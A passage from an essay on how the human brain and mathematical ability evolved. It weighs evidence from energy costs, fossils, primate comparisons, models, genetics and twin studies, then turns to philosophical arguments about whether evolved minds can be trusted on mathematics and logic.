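Selection can act on tiny differences in fitness because their effects add up over thousands of generations, but chance limits how small those differences can be. People die in accidents or have unusually large families for reasons unconnected with their genes, and in a small population this can spread a slightly harmful gene or eliminate a slightly useful one. Geneticists call this drift. As a rule of thumb, drift overwhelms selection when a gene changes fitness by less than 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding individuals. The genetic variety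 among living people suggests that human ancestors behaved, over the long run, like a population of about 10,000 breeders, which puts the threshold at 1/20,000, or 0.005 per cent.

If fitness falls in proportion to the extra energy used, 1 per cent of idle tissue lowers fitness by 0.2 per cent, which is 40 times the threshold. A new gene with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually spreading to everyone in such a population. For a gene that adds this much idle tissue, the standard formula gives a chance of less than one in a billion billion.

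The result depends on several assumptions. Idle tissue might use less energy than working tissue, since about 70 per cent of the brain's energy goes on signalling between cells and the rest on upkeep, according to *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain*. A person who needs slightly more food might also have almost as many children as anyone else, because a little extra food makes little difference except in a famine. However, the disadvantage could be greater in small children, whose brains use three times as large a share of the body's energy as adults' brains do, and who are the most likely to die of hunger.

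| Assumption about 1 per cent of idle tissue | Loss of fitness | Multiple of the drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adult share of energy, tissue as active as the rest | 0.2% | 40 |
| Share at age four or five, tissue as active as the rest | 0.66% | about 130 |
| Adult share, upkeep only | 0.06% | 12 |
| Adult share, upkeep only, and fitness falls a tenth as fast as energy use rises | 0.006% | 1.2 |

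On the last line, selection could hardly act against 1 per cent of idle tissue, but it would act against 10 per cent, where the disadvantage is ten times as large and 12 times the threshold. A small idle patch might therefore survive if the assumptions are generous enough. But Wallace thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager. The human brain is about three times that size, so most of it would have been idle, and that much idle tissue could not have survived.

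This reverses Wallace's argument. If brains use a lot of energy, his own rule about need implies that foragers needed most of their mental capacity, because otherwise they would have lost it over generations when food was scarce.

### Extra uses for working tissue

The calculation applies only to tissue that does nothing. An ability can also come from tissue that already does something useful, and then it adds almost no burden. For example, an animal that adds by the carrying rule needs no extra tissue for large sums, so selection has nothing to remove. A mutation that destroyed the ability to add large numbers would have to damage the rule, so the animal would also get small sums wrong.

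A brain region that people use to judge distances likewise needs energy whether or not they ever do geometry. Doing geometry takes some additional energy, but hard thinking raises the brain's consumption by only a few per cent, and foragers who did no geometry did not use that extra amount.

If mathematics depended on brain tissue reserved for it, that tissue would be idle in people who had never learned any mathematics. Nobody seems to have found such a region, and evidence on reading, another recent invention, suggests that a new skill can use tissue that already has a function. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, some of whom had never learned to read. A patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words in readers responded to faces and other pictures in people who could not read. Learning to read had added a response to words and partly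 displaced an older response.

In 2016 Shipra Kanjlia and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from birth while they solved spoken equations. The blind participants' visual cortex was active, and more active when the equations were harder. Sighted people who wore blindfolds showed no such response. Tissue that evolved for seeing had become involved in algebra within a person's lifetime. A cavefish lineage loses the tissue it no longer uses, but a growing human brain can often use such tissue for something else.

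The flexibility that allows extra uses has drawbacks. Evidence from fruit flies and wasps suggests that being quick to learn is itself a small burden. An animal that has to learn also makes mistakes at first that an animal with fixed responses avoids. Selection would have kept a flexible brain despite these drawbacks only if foragers benefited from the flexibility, as the evidence from tracking suggests they did. The by-product account of mathematics fails if their lives were as simple as Wallace believed.

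### Whether brains have shrunk

If selection removes tissue that people don't need, brains might have become smaller once people could rely on farmers, scribes and doctors to know things for them. Several researchers believe this has happened. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the last 10,000 years at 100 to 150 millilitres, or about a tenth. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, 29 skulls from the later Old Stone Age have an average capacity of 1,499 millilitres.

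DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date the decrease. They collected measurements of 985 skulls from the last ten million years and looked for points where the trend in brain size changed. Brains began to grow much faster about 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly after about 1.5 million years ago, and began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. The shrinkage was about 50 times as fast as the earlier growth.

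DeSilva and colleagues cite a calculation that smaller bodies would account for only about 22 millilitres of such a loss, less than a fifth of it. They also reject the idea that brains shrank because people became tamer, as dogs and cattle did, since that change would have come far earlier. They suggest instead that people began to store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, so each person needed less brain. Their model is the ant colony, which solves problems that no single ant could. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, since ants work largely by fixed routines.

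Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the same skulls and found no shrinkage. Only 23 of the skulls date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most. These 23 come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. More than half of the sample dates from the last hundred years. Of these recent skulls, 307 come from Samuel Morton's collection, which had also supplied Wallace with figures, and 165 belonged to Australian foragers, who had not lived in states or cities. The recent skulls average 1,297 millilitres, while other estimates for living people range from about 1,340 to 1,460.

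To stop the recent skulls from dominating the result, Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the measurements for each century and left out other species. They found no change at 3,000 years ago and concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years. Their criticism of the sample is convincing, but their conclusion is less secure, because averaging leaves few data points and a test with so few can easily miss a real change. Averaging also gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds.

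DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that only the date and the cause remained in doubt. The date is uncertain, and a computer model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a loss of about 20 grams that begins some 180,000 years ago. The size of the loss is uncertain too. Subtracting a modern average from the fossil average of 1,499 millilitres gives a loss of about 40 to 160 millilitres, depending on the modern average used. The fossil average comes from 29 skulls and would be too high if they happened to include more men than women.

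Selection could have shrunk the brain fast enough to fit DeSilva's date. Suppose a tenth of the brain became useless 3,000 years ago, so that people with brains a tenth larger than average used 2 per cent more energy for no benefit and had 2 per cent fewer children. Individual brains typically differ from the average by about a tenth. If half of that variation is inherited, the average brain would shrink by about 0.1 per cent in each generation, and the useless tenth would be gone after 100 generations, or 2,500 years. This estimate assumes that energy had the same effect on fitness in farming societies as it would have had among hungry foragers.

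Mathematicians have done nearly all their work in the last 3,000 years. If brains did shrink over that period, mathematics did not depend on the tissue that people lost.

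## What genes, fossils and models show about what was selected

A large brain uses so much energy that it must have benefited foragers in some way, but the energy figures can't show whether it helped them find food, attract mates or outcompete rivals. If finding food favoured intelligence, animals with difficult diets should have larger brains than their relatives. If rivalry favoured it, animals with complicated social lives should have larger brains, and if mate choice favoured it, brain size should depend on how a species mates. The by-product account is compatible with all of these, but it also predicts that mathematics appeared long after the brain reached its present form and that few genes affect mathematics alone.

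### Brains before numbers

Large brains fairly clearly came before the modern braincase shape. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, are the oldest that most researchers assign to our species, and they held brains as large as those of living people. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the braincases of 20 fossil members of our species. The oldest were long and low, and the rounded form people have today was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

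| Approximate date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | Brains of modern size |
| 100,000 to 35,000 years ago | Braincases of modern shape |
| 75,000 years ago | Criss-cross lines on ochre, Blombos Cave, South Africa |
| 70,000 to 60,000 years ago | Nine notches on a hyena bone from a Neanderthal site in France |
| 43,000 years ago | 29 notches on a baboon bone, Border Cave, southern Africa |
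| 5,300 years ago | Written numerals in Mesopotamia |
| 4,000 years ago | Place-value numerals in Mesopotamia |
| 2,300 years ago | Euclid's proofs |

Nobody can tell from notches alone whether their maker was counting. The baboon bone is a better candidate for a tally than most. Francesco d'Errico and colleagues reported in 2012 that its notches were cut with several different edges, as they would be if someone added marks on separate occasions. Counting on fingers or aloud leaves no trace, so people may have counted long before they notched bones.

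Written numerals have existed for less than 2 per cent of the time since brains reached modern size, so selection for calculation cannot have enlarged the brain. This point is common to all four replies to Wallace. The dates are harder to reconcile with theories that trace abstract thought to one late change, such as the mutation that Berwick and Chomsky place between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Geneticists estimate that the ancestors of southern African foragers such as the Ju/'hoansi began to separate from everyone else's ancestors 200,000 years ago or more. Children descended from both groups can learn mathematics, so either the ability is at least as old as the split or the mutation spread when the groups later mixed. Some mixing did occur, so the theory is still possible, but it depends on the mutation having spread this way.

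### Fruit, leaves and company

Living primate species differ in what they eat, how they mate and how many companions they have, so researchers can use them to compare the effects of food, mates and rivals. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. He found no such pattern for the share of fruit in the diet. The idea that social life drove brain growth became known as the social brain hypothesis, and it prevailed for about twenty years.

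Alex DeCasien writes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she came to the question through sexual selection. As a doctoral student, she wanted to know whether brain size depends on how a species mates. A 2006 study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, while a 2007 study had found them in species where several males and several females live together. Both teams believed their results supported the social brain hypothesis.

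*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 primate species. Older studies had used 43 at most, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. The study adjusted for body size. It also adjusted for ancestry, because ten leaf-eating monkey species that inherited a small brain from one ancestor are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size.

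A link between eating fruit and having a large brain has two possible explanations. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so a fruit-eater may need a better memory and more ingenuity. But fruit also provides more energy than leaves, and may just have supplied the energy for a large brain. Only the first explanation supports the reply to Wallace that foraging demanded intelligence.

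Most such comparisons assume that a species' brain adapts at once when its way of life changes. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) allowed for a delay in an analysis of 128 species. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. A switch to eating leaves was associated with a smaller brain, perhaps because leaf-eaters need a large gut. A switch from females living apart to mixed groups of several males and females would make the brain three times as large if it lasted for the whole 73 million years of primate history. Doubling group size, however, would make the brain 2.7 per cent smaller.

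Social life therefore matters in this analysis, but not through the number of companions. The effect of mating system is also hard to interpret. An animal in a mixed group has more potential mates and more rivals than a solitary one, so the effect could support either reply.

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, explain why studies of what drove brain growth keep disagreeing. Body size accounts for most of the differences in brain size, which leaves little for other predictors to explain, and those predictors are correlated with one another. They ran the analysis with every combination of six common predictors, and the apparent cause of brain growth depended on which they included. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found diet the most consistent predictor in primates, with some support for sociality.

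Researchers also use different measures of brain size. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses and found that social life correlated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) found that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two frontal regions. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, mattered about as much as distance for one of those regions, the frontal pole, but much less for the whole brain.

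Dunbar's social brain hypothesis still has defenders. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) argues that the main brain changes in monkeys and apes occurred in regions that handle social thinking. Outside the primates, however, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) attributes brain size in squid, octopuses and their relatives to ecology. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary, so social life is evidently not the only route to a large brain.

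The evidence slightly favours diet over social life as the explanation for larger brains, but it is a weak guide to humans. A chimpanzee's brain weighs up to 450 grams and a human's about 1,350. Whatever made one monkey's brain a tenth larger than another's may not explain a threefold difference. A correlation also can't show which came first, since a large brain may allow a species to live on difficult foods or in complicated groups.

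### A brain that has to earn its food

Instead of comparing species, González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, calculated how large a brain should evolve if it has to provide the energy it uses. Their model works as follows:

1. A female's body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age she divides the energy available for growth among the three.
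2. Part of the energy her brain uses goes into learning and remembering skills, which the model measures in bytes.
3. She uses the skills to get energy. She may work alone against nature, work with a partner against nature, compete with another individual, or join a partner against another pair.
4. A computer searches for the lifelong division of energy that leaves the most offspring, given that everyone else is doing the same.

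The figures for the brain's energy use come mainly from measurements by Kuzawa and colleagues. González-Forero and Gardner varied the shares of the four kinds of challenge until the model's adult brain and body weights matched those of real women. In the best match, people faced nature alone in 60 per cent of challenges and with a partner in 30 per cent. Another 10 per cent were contests between pairs, and none were between individuals. This mix produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, against a real average of about 1.3.

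Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because someone who can rely on a partner's skills can spend less energy on her own skills. Competition between individuals either stunted the body or ended in collapse. When every rival has a large brain, winning energy from them becomes so difficult that a female does better to stop investing in growth and breed early. In the small model of rivalry described earlier, each person kept a brain that left everyone worse off. Here, rivals compete for the same energy that their brains and bodies need, so the competition can leave them without enough energy to sustain it.

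A human-sized brain also required that learning stay useful, because the brain stops growing early if each new skill adds much less than the last. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture kept learning useful, because someone who has mastered the basics can go on learning from other people. This is an interpretation, since they did not model culture itself. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) did model it in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In their model, selection favours brains for storing and managing knowledge, including knowledge learned from others.

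The 60 per cent figure comes from fitting the model to an adult's brain and body weight, not from measuring how ancestral humans spent their time. Once three of the four shares are set, the fourth follows, so the researchers had three numbers to adjust and only two to match. The model also roughly reproduced the length of human childhood and adolescence, which counts in its favour, but other settings had been tuned to human growth.

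González-Forero and Gardner's model also counts against only one kind of rivalry. It contains only females, who compete only for energy, whereas males in the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose gain mates by outwitting rivals. González-Forero and Gardner have shown that competition for food is unlikely to have produced the human brain. Competition for mates or allies remains a possible cause, and their model does not test Miller's theory of courtship.

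### The brain as a side effect of fertility

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow a population through time. Starting from the brain and body size of an australopithecine, an early human relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, it reached the adult brain and body sizes of several later species, including ours. In the model, selection acted directly only on the number of egg follicles ready for ovulation, which determines fertility. Larger brains evolved because the same genes that enlarged the brain also increased the number of follicles later in life.

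As a simplified example, suppose a woman with a brain of size 2 obtains 10 units of food, and a woman with a brain of size 3 obtains 12. Each unit of brain uses one unit of food, and whatever is left goes into eggs. The first woman has 8 units left and the second has 9, so a gene for the larger brain spreads even though selection depends only on the number of eggs. If food were so easy to find that both women obtained 10 units, they would have 8 and 7 left, and the gene would disappear. More eggs are better in both cases, but a larger brain increases the number of eggs only in the first.

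*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), by González-Forero and Aida Gómez-Robles, concludes that the brain in this model is a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. This stretches the term. A hawk's eyes also help it reproduce by helping it catch food, and few biologists would call them a by-product of its eggs. For most of its evolutionary expansion, the brain in the model spread because its effects raised fitness, which makes it an adaptation by the usual definition.

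In the model, once brains approached human size, slightly smaller ones would have raised fertility a little, but they did not evolve. The model's genes control how much energy each tissue receives at each age and do not directly control brain size, so selection could not shrink the brain alone. Some surplus brain tissue could therefore persist despite the energy it uses, though the model gives no reason to think this surplus would be useful for mathematics.

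The model also does not fully match the fossils. When it starts near the origin of our genus, 2.8 million years ago, *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that lived before ours, reaches its full brain size by about 1.7 million years ago. Its fossils show that size only from about 600,000 years ago. The outcome also depends on the starting point. Under the conditions that produce human brains, a small-bodied ancestor can lose its brain altogether. González-Forero acknowledges that the model illustrates how the human brain could have evolved but does not establish that it evolved that way.

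### Pinker's prediction about genes

In 2010 Pinker proposed using DNA to test whether reasoning, language and cooperation evolved because they were useful. If they did, genes with large effects on them should show signs of selection. He thought such signs would count against theories that rely on a single mutation or on growth in overall brain size. His two best-known examples were *FOXP2*, a gene whose damaged form causes severe problems with speech and grammar, and *ASPM*, whose damaged form causes an abnormally small brain.

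The evidence on *FOXP2* came largely from a 2002 study by Wolfgang Enard and colleagues. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries the neighbouring stretch of DNA with it, so people become unusually alike in that part of the genome. They found this pattern around *FOXP2* and dated the spread to the last 200,000 years. But in 2007 researchers found that Neanderthals, whose line had separated from ours hundreds of thousands of years before that, had the same two changes in the protein that distinguish humans from chimpanzees.

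In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined the gene FOXP2 in hundreds of people from around the world and found no sign of recent selection. They traced the earlier signal of selection to the makeup of the original sample, which had included only 20 people. Their result removes the evidence for a recent spread but does not rule out older selection, whose signature would have faded long ago.

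*ASPM* has a similar history. In 2005 a team reported that a variant of the gene had arisen only about 5,800 years ago and was spreading fast. Others then argued that the pattern was not unusual, and in 2007 some of the original researchers found that people with the variant did not score higher on intelligence tests. There is better evidence that selection changed the gene over millions of years, in other primates as well as in humans. But *ASPM* mainly affects brain size, so it does little to support Pinker's claim that selection shaped particular mental abilities.

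Pinker also expected to find selection on genes involved in dyslexia. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no overall trend in dyslexia-linked variants over the past 15,000 years. By contrast, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* connects language ability with stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Language-linked variants in those stretches were about as common in ancient West Eurasians as they are now, which suggests that most of the change happened earlier. Pinker's prediction about language is therefore plausible, though his two examples no longer support it much.

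### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Most differences in test performance involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers combine them in a polygenic score, which adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with the trait in living people. They can also calculate this score from the DNA of someone who died 8,000 years ago.

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for selection in DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East. Migration can change how common a variant is without selection, so they tested whether ancestry and date together predicted people's variants better than ancestry alone. Over ten millennia, the average genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, where one standard deviation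 is a typical gap between an individual and the average. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

The rise is probably not an artefact of migration. For schooling, which had the largest data set, Akbari and colleagues obtained the same result using genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is separate. Studies within families, which remove much of the influence of upbringing, found a weaker effect in the same direction.

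What selection favoured is much less clear. People in the Bronze Age did not take intelligence tests or earn salaries, and the variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Carriers may have left more children because they handled a new diet better. The researchers also found similar selection on variants that affect schooling through test performance and on those that work through other traits, such as perseverance.

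The scores are also poor predictors. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* reports that one such score explains about 5.2 per cent of the differences in intelligence, yet it estimates the IQs of ancient individuals. That percentage corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 with test results, the square root of 0.052. If the score in Akbari's study were about as good, a rise of 0.74 would predict a gain of 0.17 standard deviations, or roughly 2.5 IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many variants, or smaller, because some of its weights reflect family circumstances. Scores built from Europeans' DNA also work badly in other populations, so they can't be used to rank peoples.

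Even a real increase in ability would be too recent to answer Wallace. It would have happened mostly among farmers in one part of the world, whereas children everywhere can learn mathematics. There is little sign of a rise before farming. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) reports that scores linked to cognition were flat or fell slightly in Europe between the early Upper Palaeolithic and the first farmers, though few skeletons from that period have yielded DNA. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) begins to test for selection in Africa, Asia and the Americas as well. The oldest DNA from our own species is far younger than the first brains of modern size, so ancient DNA cannot show what was selected when the capacity for mathematics probably evolved.

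### Whether mathematics has genes of its own

Wallace's 1889 argument treated mathematics as a separate faculty that fewer than one person in a hundred possesses. Twin studies can test whether it is separate by comparing one twin's mathematics with the other twin's reading. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If the two skills correlate at 0.5 across identical pairs and 0.3 across fraternal pairs, the difference of 0.2 reflects the extra half of the genes that identical twins share. Genes as a whole would then contribute about 0.4 to the correlation between the skills. The method assumes that identical twins do not also have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins do.

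In 2005 Yulia Kovas, Robert Plomin and colleagues applied this method to nearly 3,000 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain. About two-thirds of the genetic variation in mathematics was shared with reading or general intelligence, and the rest was independent of both. In 2014 Oliver Davis and colleagues used both twin comparisons and the children's DNA, and found that genes accounted for about half of the correlation between reading and mathematics at age twelve.

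Exceptional mathematical talent does not seem to differ in kind from ordinary ability. In 2009 Stephen Petrill and colleagues found that genes and upbringing mattered about as much for ten-year-old twins who scored in the top 15 per cent in mathematics as for children in general. This fits a continuous range of ability better than a faculty that most people lack, although the top 15 per cent is a much broader group than the first-class mathematicians Wallace had in mind.

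A third of the genetic variation in mathematical ability is specific to mathematics, but this does not show that selection favored that ability. Reading also has some genetic variation of its own, and it is too recent to be an adaptation. Genes that affect eyesight, attention to symbols or patience with practice could matter more for one school subject than for another without having evolved for either.

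Twin studies also measure only the differences between people. Almost everyone is born with two eyes, so genes explain almost none of the variation in the number of eyes, even though they are why people have eyes. Likewise, if the genes that make it possible to learn mathematics are the same in everyone, comparing twins or test scores will not reveal them.

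## Why evolved minds should get mathematics right

Explaining how people became able to do mathematics does not explain why their results are true. Babylonian scribes solved quadratic equations, and they also tried to predict the fate of kings from the positions of the planets. Astrology takes years to learn and involves much calculation, and foragers did not need it. Any of the replies to Wallace could therefore explain skill in astrology as easily as skill in algebra, yet astrologers' predictions are no better than guesses. Philosophers call the demand to explain why beliefs in a field tend to be true a reliability challenge, and it is unusually hard to meet for mathematics.

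### Darwin's "horrid doubt"

Darwin wrote *To William Graham 3 July 1881* (Epsilon, an online archive of scientists' letters) to thank a mathematics lecturer whose book *The Creed of Science* he was reading. He shared Graham's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, but immediately distrusted it. He wrote that a "horrid doubt" always arose about whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals were "at all trustworthy", and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

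Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, argues from Darwin's letters and autobiography that Darwin applied this doubt to grand conclusions about God and the universe and to beliefs reached by intuition without evidence, but not to all human beliefs. In *From William Graham* (1881), Graham answered that he "utterly fail[ed] to perceive the force" of the argument from animal ancestry. He thought a better reason to distrust intuitions was that people cannot agree about them as they can about what they see.

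Mathematics doesn't fit neatly on either side of Darwin's line. Mathematicians reason carefully, but from axioms, which they accept without proof, and many axioms once seemed true by intuition alone.

### Plantinga's argument

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga extended the doubt to every belief. His target was naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, sets the argument out in numbered premises, and in plain words it runs as follows:

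1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human mental faculties are reliable is low.
2. Anyone who believes in both and sees this has a reason to stop trusting their own faculties.
3. All their beliefs come from those faculties, so they have a reason to give up every belief, including naturalism and evolution.
4. Believing in naturalism and evolution together therefore defeats itself.

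Wollen illustrates the first premise with Paul, an early human who meets a tiger. Paul mistakes the tiger for the starting signal of a race, so he runs away and survives. Selection favours running away, whatever he believes. Law (2012) explains in *Plantinga's evolutionary argument* that Plantinga also relies on materialism, the view that a belief is a physical state of the brain. The physical properties of that state move the muscles, so what the belief is about may make no difference to behaviour. If so, selection cannot remove false beliefs.

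Paul's mistake saves him only once. The next day he may have to creep past a sleeping tiger, warn a child or camp far from fresh tracks, and each time he needs another false belief that happens to produce the right action. The true belief that tigers kill people works in all these cases, much as the carrying rule replaces a table of sums. Law answers the argument from materialism by claiming that what a belief is about depends partly on what it makes people do. A brain state that regularly sends thirsty people five miles south is unlikely to be the belief that there is water to the north. Selection for walking the right way would then also favour true beliefs.

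Plantinga also gave a preliminary argument, which used Bayes' theorem to argue that naturalism and evolution are improbable given that our faculties are reliable. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, found an error in it. Plantinga assumed that the probability that our faculties are reliable is close to 1, but much lower if naturalism and evolution are true. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that naturalism and evolution are both true, and a 0.1 probability that our faculties are reliable if so. Even if our faculties are certain to be reliable otherwise, the overall probability that they are reliable is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, which is not close to 1. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admitted that he had confused the probability of reliability by itself with its probability given everything we know, but said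 that the main argument was unaffected.

The second premise of the main argument is also open to question, because a naturalist has other knowledge to draw on besides naturalism and evolution. She knows, for instance, that her predictions about tigers usually succeed. Plantinga can answer that she learned this by using the faculties whose reliability is in doubt. But someone who believes that God made human minds reliable also reached that belief with human faculties, so neither of them can check their own mind without using it.

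These replies work well for beliefs about tigers and water, where mistakes have physical consequences. It is much less obvious that being wrong about prime numbers affects a person at all.

### Objects that cause nothing

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf stated the difficulty for mathematics in 1973. He compared the sentence "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentences have the same form, so the second seems to be about numbers just as the first is about cities. People know about cities because light, travellers and documents bring information from them. Numbers have no location and cause nothing, so no information can travel from them to a mathematician.

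Benacerraf assumed that knowledge requires a causal connection with the thing known, a theory many philosophers have since abandoned. In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without that assumption. He pointed out that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and that such a close match needs an explanation. He compared the case to someone whose beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal were nearly all true, although nothing connected him with the village. Field's own solution was to deny that numbers exist. He argued that physicists could in principle do without them, and that mathematics is useful because it shortens the reasoning from one physical statement to another.

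In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter traces the difficulty of explaining people's reliability about mathematics to its objectivity more than to the strangeness of its objects. Arthur Conan Doyle was reliable about Sherlock Holmes because his own decisions made the stories what they are, but no decision by mathematicians could make 17 divisible by 3. People are also reliable about objective facts that they perceive, and in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?* Schechter notes that how the senses work and how they evolved both help explain this. Neither kind of explanation seems available for facts that people don't invent and can't perceive.

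### Moral beliefs and lions

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a similar argument against the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes. Selection strongly influenced moral beliefs, such as the belief that parents should care for their children. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, those beliefs would be true only by luck. People could not correct them by reflection, because they test moral judgements against others with the same origin.

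A believer in objective morality might answer that ancestors who recognised moral truths left more children. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who judge that they should protect their children do protect them, and the children survive whether or not the judgement is true. She does not apply the argument to beliefs about cliffs and predators, because any explanation of why those beliefs were useful has to suppose that there were cliffs and predators.

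Richard Joyce, who makes a similar argument against morality, treats the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 like beliefs about cliffs and predators. He holds that any explanation of how this belief helped people survive must assume that it is true. Suppose one lion goes behind a bush on the left and another behind a bush on the right. A creature that believes 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while one that believes 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten.

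Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, answers that lions kill people and numbers do not. What matters to the creature is that there is a lion on the left, a different lion on the right, and no other lion in either place. This can be written with only "there is", "every", "and", "or", "not" and "is the same as":

- "Exactly one lion on the left" means that there is a lion on the left, and every lion on the left is the same as that one.
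- "Exactly two lions" means that there is a lion, there is a lion that is not the same as it, and every lion is the same as one or the other.

The fact that one lion on each side makes two lions is then a truth of logic about lions, and it explains the second creature's death without appeal to the numbers 1 or 2.

Critics objected that this explains only the case of lions, whereas believing that 1 + 1 = 2 also helps with berries, enemies and children. Clarke-Doane considers extending the logical truth to every property. But this requires a stronger kind of logic, and many philosophers find knowledge of that logic as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a sentence pattern with a blank in place of the word "lion".

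Clarke-Doane has shown that the survival of people who could add is no evidence that numbers exist. But we can still trust small sums, because each corresponds to a truth of logic about ordinary things. Anyone who reasons correctly about those things will get the sums right, whether or not numbers exist. This doesn't explain why we would be right about claims with no such counterpart, such as that there are infinitely many primes.

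Clarke-Doane also questions whether the debunking argument works against morality. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have held a false one instead. If evolution was bound to make people believe that they should care for their children, and this belief could not have been false, then it is safe, whatever the reason evolution produced it. He suggests that an argument can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving a reason to doubt that they are safe, or that people would have given them up had they been false. Basic beliefs about arithmetic would also withstand such an argument.

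Safety seems too weak to explain reliability. A broken calculator that always shows 4 could not easily give a wrong answer to 2 + 2, yet nobody would rely on it for arithmetic. This example does not refute Clarke-Doane's principle, which concerns all the beliefs of a kind at once. But the calculator is right only because someone happened to ask the right question, and answering a reliability challenge requires evidence that mathematicians are not right by similar luck.

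### The reliability of logic

If foragers needed logic more than numbers, the question is why their logic was correct. Schechter's answer starts with rules of inference. Someone who knows that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it is not in the nearer one, can conclude that it is in the farther one. The conclusion adds no information, but it puts what the person knows in a form they can act on.

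Such rules work far beyond the situations in which selection could have favoured them. They work for statements of any length and on any subject, including the geology of Mars, and would work even if the world were very different. Schechter proposes that selection favoured rules that were accurate about matters such as food and danger and took little effort to store and use. As with the carrying rule, limiting such a rule would take an extra condition, so the simplest suitable rule also holds everywhere. He calls people's reliability about logic "a byproduct of a byproduct", since it follows from generally reliable rules, which follow from selection for simple rules that worked in a few areas.

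An evolutionary account still has to explain why a roughly accurate rule would not have been enough. Schechter points to long-term planning, where mistakes can be disastrous and there is time to think. Planning also draws on information from many sources, which deduction can combine.

He offers this only as a possible history, and there is a good case for another. *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, argues that people developed deduction gradually through culture and have to learn it. It rejects the idea that people must have had the skill before they invented logic, comparing this to the idea that birds needed fully formed wings before they could fly. People also make frequent errors in experiments. Most of Moshman and Geil's students, for example, failed the logic puzzle when working alone. Schechter treats such errors as slips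 in applying sound rules. If the post is right, selection explains only the beginnings of deduction, and something else must explain why people kept the correct rules and discarded the others.

### Whether fitness beats truth

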